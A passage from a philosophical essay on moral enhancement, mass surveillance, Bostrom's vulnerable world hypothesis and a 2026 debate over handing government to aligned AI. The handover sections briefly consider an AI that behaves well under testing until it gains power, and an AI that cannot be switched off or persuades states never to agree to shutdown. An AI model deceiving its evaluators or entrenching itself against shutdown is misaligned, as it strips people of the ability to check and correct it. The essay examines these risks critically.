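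This is a strong argument against replacing humanity soon, and it doesn't require believing that humans are better than machines or feeling loyal to humanity. It also appeals to some people who think we decide what has moral worth rather than discover it, since they too may need time to work out what they care about. In the meantime, good successors could live alongside humans instead of replacing them.

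Slow change gives people time to notice mistakes, but people may also lose the ability to recognise those mistakes. Suppose a long series of small alterations weakened people's capacity for love. Each generation would compare itself with its parents, who had already lost some of that capacity, and might see nothing wrong. If some people remained unaltered, later generations could see what had changed and might be able to reverse it.

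## The argument for surveillance and moral enhancement as protection from catastrophe

Humanity can change slowly only if it survives long enough. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that it may not survive unless people become morally better, probably with the help of drugs or genetic changes. They also think people should be ready to give up privacy so that states can catch terrorists. They think ordinary human motives have become too dangerous, but they don't want machines to replace us.

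### Small-group morality and modern weapons

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that our moral feelings evolved for life in small groups and still suit that life, so we care about family and friends but easily distrust strangers. For most of history, everyone in a group knew everyone else, and people's tools affected only the near future and the immediate surroundings. In the middle of the last century, a few states gained the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. This century, perhaps millions of people will gain similar power through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism.

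They add that harming people is easier than helping them. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save that many. A human life depends on many conditions, and removing one can end it, while sustaining it requires keeping nearly all of them in place. The worst possible act, which they call Ultimate Harm, would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, but no good deed could guarantee that such life continued for ever.

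The bioethicist John Harris (2010) rejects this premise in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, citing Jasper Schuringa, who helped stop a man from blowing up an airliner with 290 people on board, and the vaccines that ended smallpox. Persson and Savulescu reply that Schuringa could save people only because someone was already threatening them. They add that eradicating smallpox took ten years and had to cover every country, whereas terrorists who released the virus at major airports could kill as many people much faster. Persson and Savulescu are probably right about most weapons, but a good defence can sometimes be in place before an attack.

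Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They think both have a biological basis, because identical twins resemble each other in these traits and women seem to have more empathy than men on average. This is weak evidence that a treatment would work, since genes can influence a trait that no drug can safely improve. They admit that effective treatments are not imminent and may come too late.

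### Why partial enhancement isn't enough

Suppose ten million people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using them in any year. We should then expect ten attacks a year, so at least one is nearly certain. In general, if *n* people each have a yearly chance *p*, the chance that at least one of them acts within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

| Policy | Expected attacks per year | Chance of an attack within a year | Chance within twenty years |
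|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | over 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| Enhancement makes everyone 99% less likely to attack | 0.1 | about 10% | about 86% |
| The same enhancement, and police stop 99% of the remaining attacks | 0.001 | 0.1% | 2% |
| No enhancement, but only 1,000 people have the means | 0.001 | 0.1% | 2% |

Even a remarkably effective moral enhancement that removed 99 per cent of the danger would leave catastrophe likely within a generation. To reduce the twenty-year risk to 1 per cent, enhancement alone would have to make people 99.995 per cent less likely to attack.

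Voluntary programmes also risk missing the most dangerous people, who may be the ones who refuse. Suppose a perfect treatment reaches 99 per cent of the ten million, but those who refuse it are ten times as dangerous as the average. We should then expect one attack a year on average, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one in any given year. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu argued that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, partly because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. They have since taken no firm position on compulsion.

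These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If we expected only one attack in a thousand years, halving everyone's willingness to attack would roughly halve the risk, and a modest voluntary programme would be well worth having. The last row of the table shows that keeping weapons out of people's hands can reduce the risk as much as changing their motives.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

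In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning physics research would only have delayed the discovery, and governments could not have confiscated all the glass.

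His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

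- States can't watch and stop their citizens reliably enough to prevent almost every serious crime.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are selfish, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

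| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs | Preventive policing |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause devastation | Whoever launches nuclear missiles first wins safely | Global governance |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people each gain by doing a little damage | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees | Global governance and enforceable rules |
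| 0 | People use a technology without knowing that it will cause disaster | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by everyone who could use it |

Type 0 is less far-fetched than the example suggests. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had misjudged how one isotope of lithium would behave.

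Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much against Type 1. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because we don't know whether a new weapon would devastate civilisation if one person used it or only if thousands did. If the number of users needed could plausibly span three to six orders of magnitude, halving the residual makes a difference in only a narrow band of cases.

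Moral enhancement does little better against Type 2b. Suppose half of humanity would do some slight damage in return for 1 per cent of a year's income. If greater altruism meant they would do it only for 2 per cent, this would prevent disaster only when the gain on offer lay between those two figures. Moral enhancement looks more useful against Type 2a, where changing the attitudes of a few governments could be enough. Bostrom adds that slightly kinder populations might support stronger international institutions.

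### The high-tech panopticon

The remaining protection against Type 1 is to catch attackers before they act. In Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI systems analyse the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to human "freedom officers", who can question the wearer or send the police. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and other people and programs monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how governments might misuse the system.

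Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the tags cost about $140 per person per year, but he offers no detailed costing. Mistakes might be a bigger obstacle than money. If one person in a million is planning an attack, there are about 8,000 plotters in a world of eight billion. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag about eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

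Bostrom argues that waiting until a black ball appears could be too late, because a working panopticon would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours before an attack. One possibility is to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can switch the system on. He also thinks that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse system from being built in a panic.

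Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis gives us a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that other reasons might outweigh it. He doesn't conclude that anyone should build the panopticon, and he says almost nothing about the drawbacks. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument also applies only to acts that nearly everyone condemns, so a government that used the tags to find tax evaders or dissidents could not cite it.

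### Is there a right not to be watched?

Persson and Savulescu go further and deny that people have a moral right to privacy. Sotala (2012), in *Book review*, complains that their book dismisses this right in four pages and considers only two defences of it, that snooping involves trespass and that it makes people uncomfortable. Sotala says the book overlooks people with odd but harmless desires, whom others would shun if they knew. Sotala also expects watched people to censor themselves. As everyone became more cautious, behaviour that is now normal would start to look suspicious, and the resulting misery might outweigh the suffering from several nuclear terrorist attacks.

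In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu answer another critic, Jan Christoph Bublitz. They argue that learning something about a person doesn't in itself violate that person's rights, though how one learns it or what one does with it can. They accept that the law may still protect privacy, for example by banning stalking, because people who follow someone for weeks are probably planning something the victim wouldn't agree to.

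If, as in this reply, the risk of misuse justifies laws against stalking, it also justifies laws against governments watching everyone all the time, since a government can do far more with what it learns. Sotala's main worries are also about misuse, so they still apply even if there is no basic moral right to privacy.

### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's main objection to moral enhancement is about freedom. He quotes John Milton's God, who made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks people deserve no credit for choosing well if they can't choose badly, and that freedom may be even more precious than life.

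Persson and Savulescu reply that enhancement would leave people some freedom on either account of what freedom requires. If people can be free even though earlier causes fully determine their choices, enhancement just makes those causes produce good choices more often, as they already do in the most virtuous people. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines our choices, enhancement can't fully determine them either, so some freedom to fall will remain. This argument is convincing for treatments that give people more sympathy and leave them to decide what to do, but less so for devices that block decisions, such as the imaginary mind-reading "God Machine".

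*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?* (2021) objects that even people who consent to such treatments passively receive a change that bypasses their reasoning. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply that they want people to feel more sympathy *in response to reasons for it*, so a drug that stopped people from noticing who was suffering wouldn't count. They also argue that the freedom to commit atrocities is worth very little compared with the harm to the victims. Harris may prefer death to losing his own freedom, but a terrorist's victims don't get to make that choice.

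Harris also has a more practical objection. He fears that a treatment might dull our hatred of torturers along with our hatred of other races, and he trusts education and better thinking more. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warns that a "global village idiot" could cause a disaster without meaning any harm. Suppose each of the ten million people in the worked example also has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of causing a catastrophe by accident. Even if enhancement made everyone morally perfect, the chance of a catastrophe would still be 63 per cent a year. Persson and Savulescu agree that carelessness is dangerous and say that moral enhancement is necessary but not sufficient. They see no reason why researchers can't work on cognitive and moral enhancement at the same time.

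### Survival without freedom

In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) describe three possible futures: extinction, totalitarian rule and a world of people who have chosen to become morally better. They think freedom is essential to being human, so a state that forces enhancement on its citizens already does some of the harm it hopes to prevent. They think it would be a mistake to pursue survival by any means, and they favor voluntary enhancement, which should give people a longer view of the future and more respect for one another's liberty.

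They are right that some sacrifices are too great to make even for survival, but they also say that totalitarianism is less harmful than extinction. Their case therefore depends on whether the voluntary option would work. They claim only that it might greatly reduce the danger, and it would probably fail against Type 1 threats because some people would refuse it. It is more likely to work on problems such as climate change, where it doesn't matter if a few people refuse to help.

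Persson and Savulescu might defend compulsory enhancement by pointing out that we already make children go to school. Rakić and Ćirković accept that it could in theory be as harmless as schooling, but they doubt it would stay that way. They warn that the longer a means of repression exists, the more likely someone is to use it disastrously.

The economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more (Econlib, 2008). He fears that people who want a world government to protect us from other catastrophes could bring about this greater one. He had earlier observed that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last very long (Econlib, 2005). Killing in the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and China became less repressive after Mao.

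*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes the end of totalitarian regimes to outside forces, resistance at home and gradual changes in values. A world government would have no outside enemies, and a panopticon could help it crush resistance. Rakić and Ćirković add, following Caplan, that life extension could spare it the power struggles that follow a dictator's death.

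Surveillance is attractive because small risks of catastrophe add up over time, but the risk of its abuse adds up in the same way. If a global surveillance system had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of falling permanently into a tyrant's hands, the chance over a thousand years would be 63 per cent. Bostrom's safeguards could lower the yearly risk, but they would have to work for as long as the system existed. Since nobody can accurately estimate either this risk or the risk from black balls, his argument is far from enough to justify building a panopticon today.

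Surveillance could also create some of the enemies it is supposed to catch. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. If the police stopped nine attacks out of ten but oppression made ten times as many people want to attack, as many attacks would succeed as before. We can't learn from a novel how large the effect is. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that moral enhancement could also make some kinds of malicious agent more dangerous. A person who thinks the Earth would be better off without us might become readier to act if they felt the suffering of animals more deeply.

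Ćirković would rather discourage extremism and map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can avoid the black balls. Bostrom thinks halting all technological progress is hopeless, but he too favours delaying dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones. He suggests, for instance, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine. This approach, shown in the last row of the worked example, threatens freedom much less than a panopticon does, but it won't help if the ingredients of a weapon are already widely available.

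### Who would enhance whom?

Sparrow, who warned about post-persons, points out in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* that moral enhancement would have to reach the whole of society to work as its advocates claim. He doubts that it would ever be effective, but he thinks that even trying it would threaten equal social and political relations. Someone would have to decide which motives need correcting, and everybody else would have to accept the correction. Persson and Savulescu defend enhancement by saying that parents and teachers also shape children without their consent, but children grow up to be their teachers' equals, while adults treated by the state might always remain subordinate to it.

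The people in charge would also have the ordinary human failings that supposedly make enhancement necessary. *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (Andersson, 2014) raises a similar problem. If voters won't make small sacrifices for strangers, they may not vote to have their own selfishness removed, and leaders who favour their own group may give everyone else a treatment that makes them easier to rule.

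Some philosophers would respond by giving up some political equality. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons use John Rawls's test of justice, which asks what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. They argue that such people would care greatly about existential risk and so would have reason not to insist on democracy, which may not always minimise that risk. This argument doesn't show that any other system would be safer.

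Universal enhancement could also reduce human variety. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (2014), a review of published arguments, lists sixteen works under the objection that enhancement might undermine moral diversity and debate. Bostrom includes a wide range of human motives among the conditions that make the world vulnerable. To prevent Type 1 attacks, however, a treatment would only have to remove the wish to kill on a vast scale, which would reduce variety much less than making everyone equally altruistic.

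### Would digital minds be safer?

Digital minds could be made safer than humans with less loss of freedom, because their makers could choose their motives before running them. Nobody would lose a freedom they already had, just as a policy that changes who is born leaves nobody worse off in Parfit's cases. If such minds acted for good reasons, they would be no less free than a human who is kind by nature, even though Harris could say they were never free to fall.

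Inspectors could also examine a digital mind directly, although they might read every number in its program without understanding its intentions. Copying would save them a great deal of work. Suppose that one in every hundred minds they approve has a murderous disposition that they missed. If they approve ten million minds of different designs, about 100,000 will be murderous. If they approve one mind and make ten million copies, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will be murderous and a 1 per cent chance that all will be, with no well-meaning minds to raise the alarm. A cautious government would therefore have a safety reason to fill the world with copies of a single mind, even though this would greatly reduce variety.

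Criminals could copy digital minds too. One stolen or malicious mind could become thousands overnight, so the authorities would have to monitor every computer capable of running one.

Uploaded people would have more to lose from surveillance and moral enhancement than newly designed minds, because they would bring human memories, secrets and grudges. Persson and Savulescu distinguish learning what is in someone's mind from changing it. That distinction would be hard to enforce for an upload, since anyone with full control of the computer running it could do both.

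## The argument over letting AI govern

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012), Savulescu and Persson imagined a computer, the God Machine, that monitors the thoughts, desires and intentions of everyone, not just uploaded people, and can alter them almost instantly without the person noticing. It doesn't intervene in white lies or petty cheating. But if someone intends to commit murder and would otherwise do it, the machine changes the intention, which feels to that person like a change of heart.

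Most people would lose very little under the God Machine. Someone who never intends a great wrong would act on their own reasons all their life, and could still behave badly in smaller ways. Even a person in a murderous rage would have the chance to reconsider first, and would lose only the ability to go through with it. Prison takes away that ability too, but a prisoner can go on hating his enemy and insisting that he was right to attack him. The God Machine removes the intention to do wrong, and with it some self-knowledge, since nobody who abandoned a violent plan could tell whether the machine had changed their mind.

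Savulescu and Persson again put the victims' lives above this loss of freedom. Their argument is persuasive for murder but less so for wrongs that people disagree about. A machine that prevented every killing would have stopped the German officers who tried to blow up Hitler in 1944. It would have made their plot unnecessary only if it had also been connected to Hitler. So a great deal depends on who writes the list of great wrongs, which after a handover might be the AI itself, and on whether the powerful are exempt.

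### Alexander's five arrangements

Handover became a public controversy in the autumn of 2026. In October, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended it in an essay called *Against Against Handover*. Michael Parekh, in *AI* (2026), reports that Alexander distinguishes it sharply from successionism. Supporters of handover still put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs, meaning AIs whose aims fit those of the people they serve, might look after those interests best if they were in charge. Alexander finds this plausible. He considers five arrangements, whose names suggest how each would work:

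- **Kemalist AI** would be a referee. The Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic, overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and later gave power back to civilians. An AI in this role would keep out of ordinary politics unless someone threatened the constitution.
- **President Claude**, named after Anthropic's AI model, would put an AI in an office that humans hold now.
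- **Parliament of Angels** would divide power among several benevolent AIs, so that no single one ruled alone.
- **Night Watchman** takes its name from the minimal state of political philosophy, which protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone.
- **God** would be an AI with no set job at all. Once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, they would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

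Teslo thinks Alexander favours the fifth. The arrangements differ in how much the AI decides and in how easily people could get rid of it. A night watchman would have a narrower job than a president, but if it controlled all the weapons, nobody could dismiss it. The Turkish precedent is not very reassuring either, because the regime that followed the 1960 coup hanged the prime minister the army had removed.

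Alexander's premise is that the state is a service provider, which we should judge by how well it supplies safety, courts and roads. If that is all a state is for, refusing a better supplier because it isn't human looks like refusing the best surgeon in the hospital. Elections are then a way to remove bad suppliers, and people could give up elections if the supplier were never bad.

Many people who fought for independence from an empire would have rejected this premise. They wanted to run their own country, even if foreigners could have run it more efficiently. Even if the premise is true, it doesn't clearly support the fifth arrangement. Customers can escape a bad supplier by going elsewhere, but nobody could do that if one AI arranged the whole world. Someone who thinks of the state as a service should therefore be especially reluctant to accept an arrangement they could never leave.

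### What AI 2040 would hand over

The most detailed plan for a handover is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which six researchers published in July 2026. They present their "Plan A" as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, which then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The researchers fear that otherwise, if AI doesn't kill everyone, a few people or even one person will control the world's only superintelligences for some months and could take over the world. They see their plan as protection against human dictators as well as AI.

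Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains the timetable in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the mid-2030s the two countries stop at AIs about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, and spend roughly a decade using them to work on alignment and most other problems. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer" for humans. An American president or Chinese leader would still make everyday decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them if someone seized power and tried to do so for no reason.

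This is close to Alexander's referee. It also interferes less with people's minds than the God Machine does, because a general could still want to start a nuclear war. Alexander argues for it on the grounds that the remaining dangers come from humans. The treaty might collapse, one side might cheat, or somebody might start a war, and AIs with the final say could prevent these. The AIs would then be in no hurry to build anything smarter than themselves. In the scenario they begin soon after the handover, but Alexander says that if they asked to wait until 2100 to make sure it was safe, people should agree.

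The division between the two layers is less secure than it looks. A president's order to send troops into a neighbouring country is a policy decision, but it could also start a nuclear war. Somebody has to decide which layer the order belongs to, and whoever controls the missiles is in the best position to do so. Alexander writes that the AIs would "continue to let humans run the policy layer" because they are aligned, which means that humans would govern only with the AIs' permission. The AIs' role would also grow after superintelligence arrived. They would answer whichever philosophical questions have answers and, in consultation with human governments, help plan humanity's future in space.

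### Trusting the ruler

Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. An AI that wanted power would have good reason to behave well until it had power. Suppose one candidate in ten would abuse absolute power, and the trustworthy ones always pass every test. If the tests catch 90 per cent of the untrustworthy ones, the chance that a passing AI is untrustworthy falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if untrustworthy AIs are clever enough to pass every time, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many tests there are.

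One reply is that we can't verify the benevolence of human rulers either, and we let them control nuclear weapons. But human rulers grow old and need soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey them, while a ruling AI would have neither weakness. Plan A offers a better reply, that people would work with human-level AIs for years before handing over anything, and would hand over power only when they were very certain. If Teslo is right that such certainty is impossible, Plan A's own condition is never met and nobody should hand over power. The danger is that people might accept less certainty. Alexander himself expects the treaty to become fragile after a decade or two, so governments would face pressure to declare the AIs trustworthy before it collapsed.

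Jack Despain Zhou doubts that there is anything for an AI to be perfectly aligned with. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), he rejects the idea of coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were more like the people they wished to be. Some AI researchers have hoped that a superintelligence could act on this. Zhou thinks that even one person is a coalition of conflicting wills, and that a society certainly is. He argues that no ruler can let all of them win, so a permanent peace would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

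Every political system has losers, but in a democracy they can try again at the next election. An AI that had arranged the world to its satisfaction might have no reason to give them another chance. Zhou's argument is therefore powerful against the fifth arrangement. But a referee that only prevented coups and nuclear wars would leave most human quarrels unsettled, and the people it permanently defeated would mostly be those who wanted to start a coup or a nuclear war. Zhou would still object, because he believes no good can come of anyone having absolute power, whatever they promise to do with it.

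### Consent and the way back

Zhou states for the record, "I do not consent." Teslo doesn't see how the plan accounts for the consent of most of humanity, or what democracy would mean afterwards. Connor Williams (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that handover is extremely unpopular with the public.

Supporters could answer that nobody alive consented to the state they were born into, and that if companies keep racing, people will get a superintelligence without being asked. The second point is a good reason to stop the race, but it doesn't justify letting an AI govern without asking the public. Governments could hold a referendum. People who voted no would have to live under the result, as they do with ordinary laws, but they couldn't campaign to repeal it.

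A handover could include a right to take power back, but the people the AI is there to stop could use that right too. A president planning a coup, for example, would start by switching off the AI. Requiring many countries to agree to a shutdown would make this harder, though a clever AI might persuade enough of them never to agree. The arrangements that best protect against human tyrants are therefore the hardest to reverse.

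Irreversibility would matter less if leaving humans in charge were safe. Alexander argues that waiting longer reduces the risk from AI but prolongs exposure to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and political decay. Suppose that handing over power today carries a 5 per cent risk of permanent disaster, that more research would reduce this to 1 per cent, and that each further year of human rule carries a risk of 0.1 per cent.

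| Choice | Total risk of permanent disaster |
|---|---|
| Hand over now | 5% |
| Research for 20 years, then hand over | about 3% |
| Research for 100 years, then hand over | about 10% |
| Never hand over | over 5% after 52 years, and still rising |

These figures are made up, but they show why Alexander would wait decades but not centuries. Like his argument, the table counts a future in which humans are safe and powerless as a complete success, and Teslo denies that it would be one.

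### Well treated and still ruled

In Plan A, ordinary people become extraordinarily rich. Each receives a yearly dividend that starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for the collapse in prices. This would not satisfy Teslo. She describes handover as leaving humans comfortably maintained in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide, and she thinks this promised utopia is closer to a dystopia.

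Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit offer a possible explanation. They hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, even if the master never gives an order, because the slave depends on the master's goodwill. Humans who kept the policy layer only because the AIs chose to let them would be in the same position, as would the humans in Bernard Williams's story whom reasonable aliens offer to manage.

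Supporters of handover might say the comparison is unfair. A master could become cruel tomorrow, but a fully aligned AI could not, because it would have no wish to. If that were guaranteed, people would have much less to fear. But they would still have no control over the AI, and Pettit's kind of freedom requires such control. Someone could value this freedom and still think it matters less than avoiding nuclear war. People protected by a much stronger ally already make a similar bargain, although they can usually leave the alliance.

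Zhou and Teslo also fear that human effort would lose its point. Zhou watched a friend use Claude to break a world record for completing the video game Pokémon Blue with the help of software tools. The friend had never attempted such a run, and it took a couple of days of prompting. Zhou worked for years on his writing style, and he now finds Claude's style in conference slides, videos and articles by people with serious reputations. He thinks the only future worth building is one that lets people perfect themselves. Teslo has heard no satisfying explanation of how people would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work.

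This is a real loss, but most of it doesn't come from handover. If AIs can do everything better, a novelist or an engineer has the same problem under a human government. People could also keep many of their pursuits, as millions still play chess although computers have long been unbeatable. Politics is different, because people campaign and vote to decide something. Under the fifth arrangement, an election would matter about as much as a school's mock election, whereas under Plan A it could still decide taxes and schools.

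### The companies' denials

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies supports some version of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Her estimate is an impression, not a survey result, and she had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published the essay. The best-known people in the companies say they oppose handover.

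On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejected the charge. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the report was uncharitable, since anyone who lets an AI write software lets it make some decisions. He adds that "top AI executives" here largely means OpenAI, a competitor. He also finds that the denial fits Amodei's earlier public statements. The closest thing to an exception he found was a 2023 Anthropic slide, apparently the one that Zhou quotes as envisioning a "utopia ruled by God in a box".

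Williams doesn't believe the denial. He thinks readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh mentions that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke of expecting a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. Parekh also notes that Amodei once called Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AIs run a society of contented humans, the closest picture of a good future. But admiring such a society doesn't commit Amodei to building it, and Brown doesn't speak for Amodei, who is the chief executive. The evidence shows that people near the top of Anthropic have taken handover seriously, which is less than Williams claims.

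Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, have also disowned handover. The policy writer Dean Ball calls handover "the silent consensus". Barak wants humans to stay in control, helped by trustworthy AIs that keep ahead of the untrustworthy ones, but he expects people to lose control quickly on the present course. His alternative requires limiting the speed of progress, and he says he doesn't know a good way to set or implement a limit.

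Mowshowitz sees this as the problem with all the denials. He accepts that most companies and their leaders know handover is deeply unwanted, but he thinks they have nothing better to offer. A company can sincerely oppose handover and still bring it about. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" says organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever they set out to do, because those that embrace it succeed. If each firm and ministry hands over its decisions one at a time to keep up with its rivals, humans could lose the final say without anyone having proposed it.

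### Is there another way to decide?

Mowshowitz says that not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids handover and isn't at least as doomed. The other proposals he has seen either involve something worse or would soon fail. He hasn't proved that nothing else could work, and he would like somebody to come up with a better plan. His view still creates a difficulty for Alexander's critics, because anyone who wants both superintelligence and human rule needs to explain why humans would keep the final say over beings that outthink them. Teslo and Zhou can avoid this difficulty by opposing superintelligence as well, if it can be stopped. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's researchers think people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it.

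Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, are more interested in who should make such decisions. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Organisers usually choose the members of such assemblies by lot, so that ordinary people can study and deliberate on a question. Landemore and Tang want theirs to help slow the AI race. In September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said they favoured a slower pace, but none of them could safely slow down alone.

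They compare the race to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A stag will feed all the hunters for days, but they can catch it only if everyone stays at their post. Each of them could leave to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal. If a share of the stag is worth four hares, a hunter with one companion should stay when the companion is more than 25 per cent likely to stay. With five companions who decide independently, each has to be at least 76 per cent likely to stay. All the hunters prefer a share of the stag to a hare, so they need assurance about one another more than a ruler who forces them to stay.

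Landemore and Tang think AI companies and countries need inspection and a witness everyone believes to be assured that the others will slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but evaluators whom the companies engage, and who use the companies' own definitions of danger, won't reassure a rival government. An assembly that belongs to neither side might reassure it. This would fail if a company or country would rather win the race than have everyone slow down, because it would keep racing however much it trusted the others.

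Landemore and Tang designed their proposal to address the pace of AI, but such an assembly could also consider whether to hand over power at all, and which powers. Its members would have no stake in a particular company, and they could refuse a handover. A few hundred people chosen by lot can't consent on behalf of eight billion, or of anyone born later, so their approval would not answer Zhou. Their refusal would be easier to respect, because humanity could always reconsider.

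## What human diversity is worth

Landemore and Tang want their assembly to represent humanity's diversity, and Shiller promises artificial populations more varied than ours. All three assume that diversity is good, but there are several kinds. Genetic diversity is the range of gene variants in a population. Bodily diversity includes differences in size, strength, senses and disability, many of which come from accidents or old age. Psychological diversity covers temperaments, talents and ways of thinking, while cultural diversity covers languages, religions, customs and moral codes. A population can have one kind without the others. Clones, for example, could speak many languages.

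People also value variety for different reasons. They may value it for its own sake, or they may value it instrumentally, as insurance against disasters nobody can foresee or because people who think differently solve problems better together.

### Is variety good for its own sake?

Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, imagine that the universe is about to end and only one small capsule will survive. We can fill it with one each of three kinds of object, or with several of the same kind. We know only that the kinds differ from one another. Baum and Owe would include one of each, although nobody will ever see or use the objects. They would also prefer a more varied group of three people, provided everyone's life went equally well.

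If we share this intuition, variety has some value that doesn't depend on its uses. But the example holds everything else equal, so it shows only that variety can decide between otherwise equally good options. Baum and Owe suspect that variety has little value compared with other things. They also struggle with the case of a capsule that must contain three people in excruciating pain, and tentatively prefer that all three suffer the same kind. So perhaps variety improves a collection only if its members are worth having.

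Some philosophers think diversity has little or no such value. Bouville points out that women are under-represented in prisons, so we could make prisons more diverse by locking up more women. Bouville and Sarkar also observe that a healthy, wealthy population would become more diverse if some of its members became sick or poor. Baum and Owe reply that the health and wealth examples vary the amount of a good thing, whereas people who value diversity usually have different types in mind. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't settle cases where people disagree about whether a trait is a different type of body or a smaller amount of health.

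Levy imagines an "assimilation machine" that painlessly turns willing members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the majority culture. They might be better off, yet most of us would feel that something had gone wrong once the last of them had changed. Levy argues that the value of diversity can't fully explain this feeling, because a world with thousands of cultures is almost as diverse after losing one. We seem to care about the particular culture, much as Cohen cares about a particular church.

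Moral diversity is even harder to value for its own sake. As Baum and Owe note, someone confident in their own moral views will think that people with different views are often pursuing the wrong ends. Such a person may still want others to disagree, in case their own views are mistaken, but then they value the disagreement as a safeguard.

### Disability as something worth keeping

The disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson makes the best-known argument for preserving disability, a kind of human variety that most people would eliminate. In *The Case for Conserving Disability* (2012), she attacks what she calls "eugenic logic", the assumption that the world would be better without disability. On her account, disability occurs when a body's shape and function conflict with the world around it. Since almost everyone who lives long enough will become disabled, she regards disability as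 part of the human condition.

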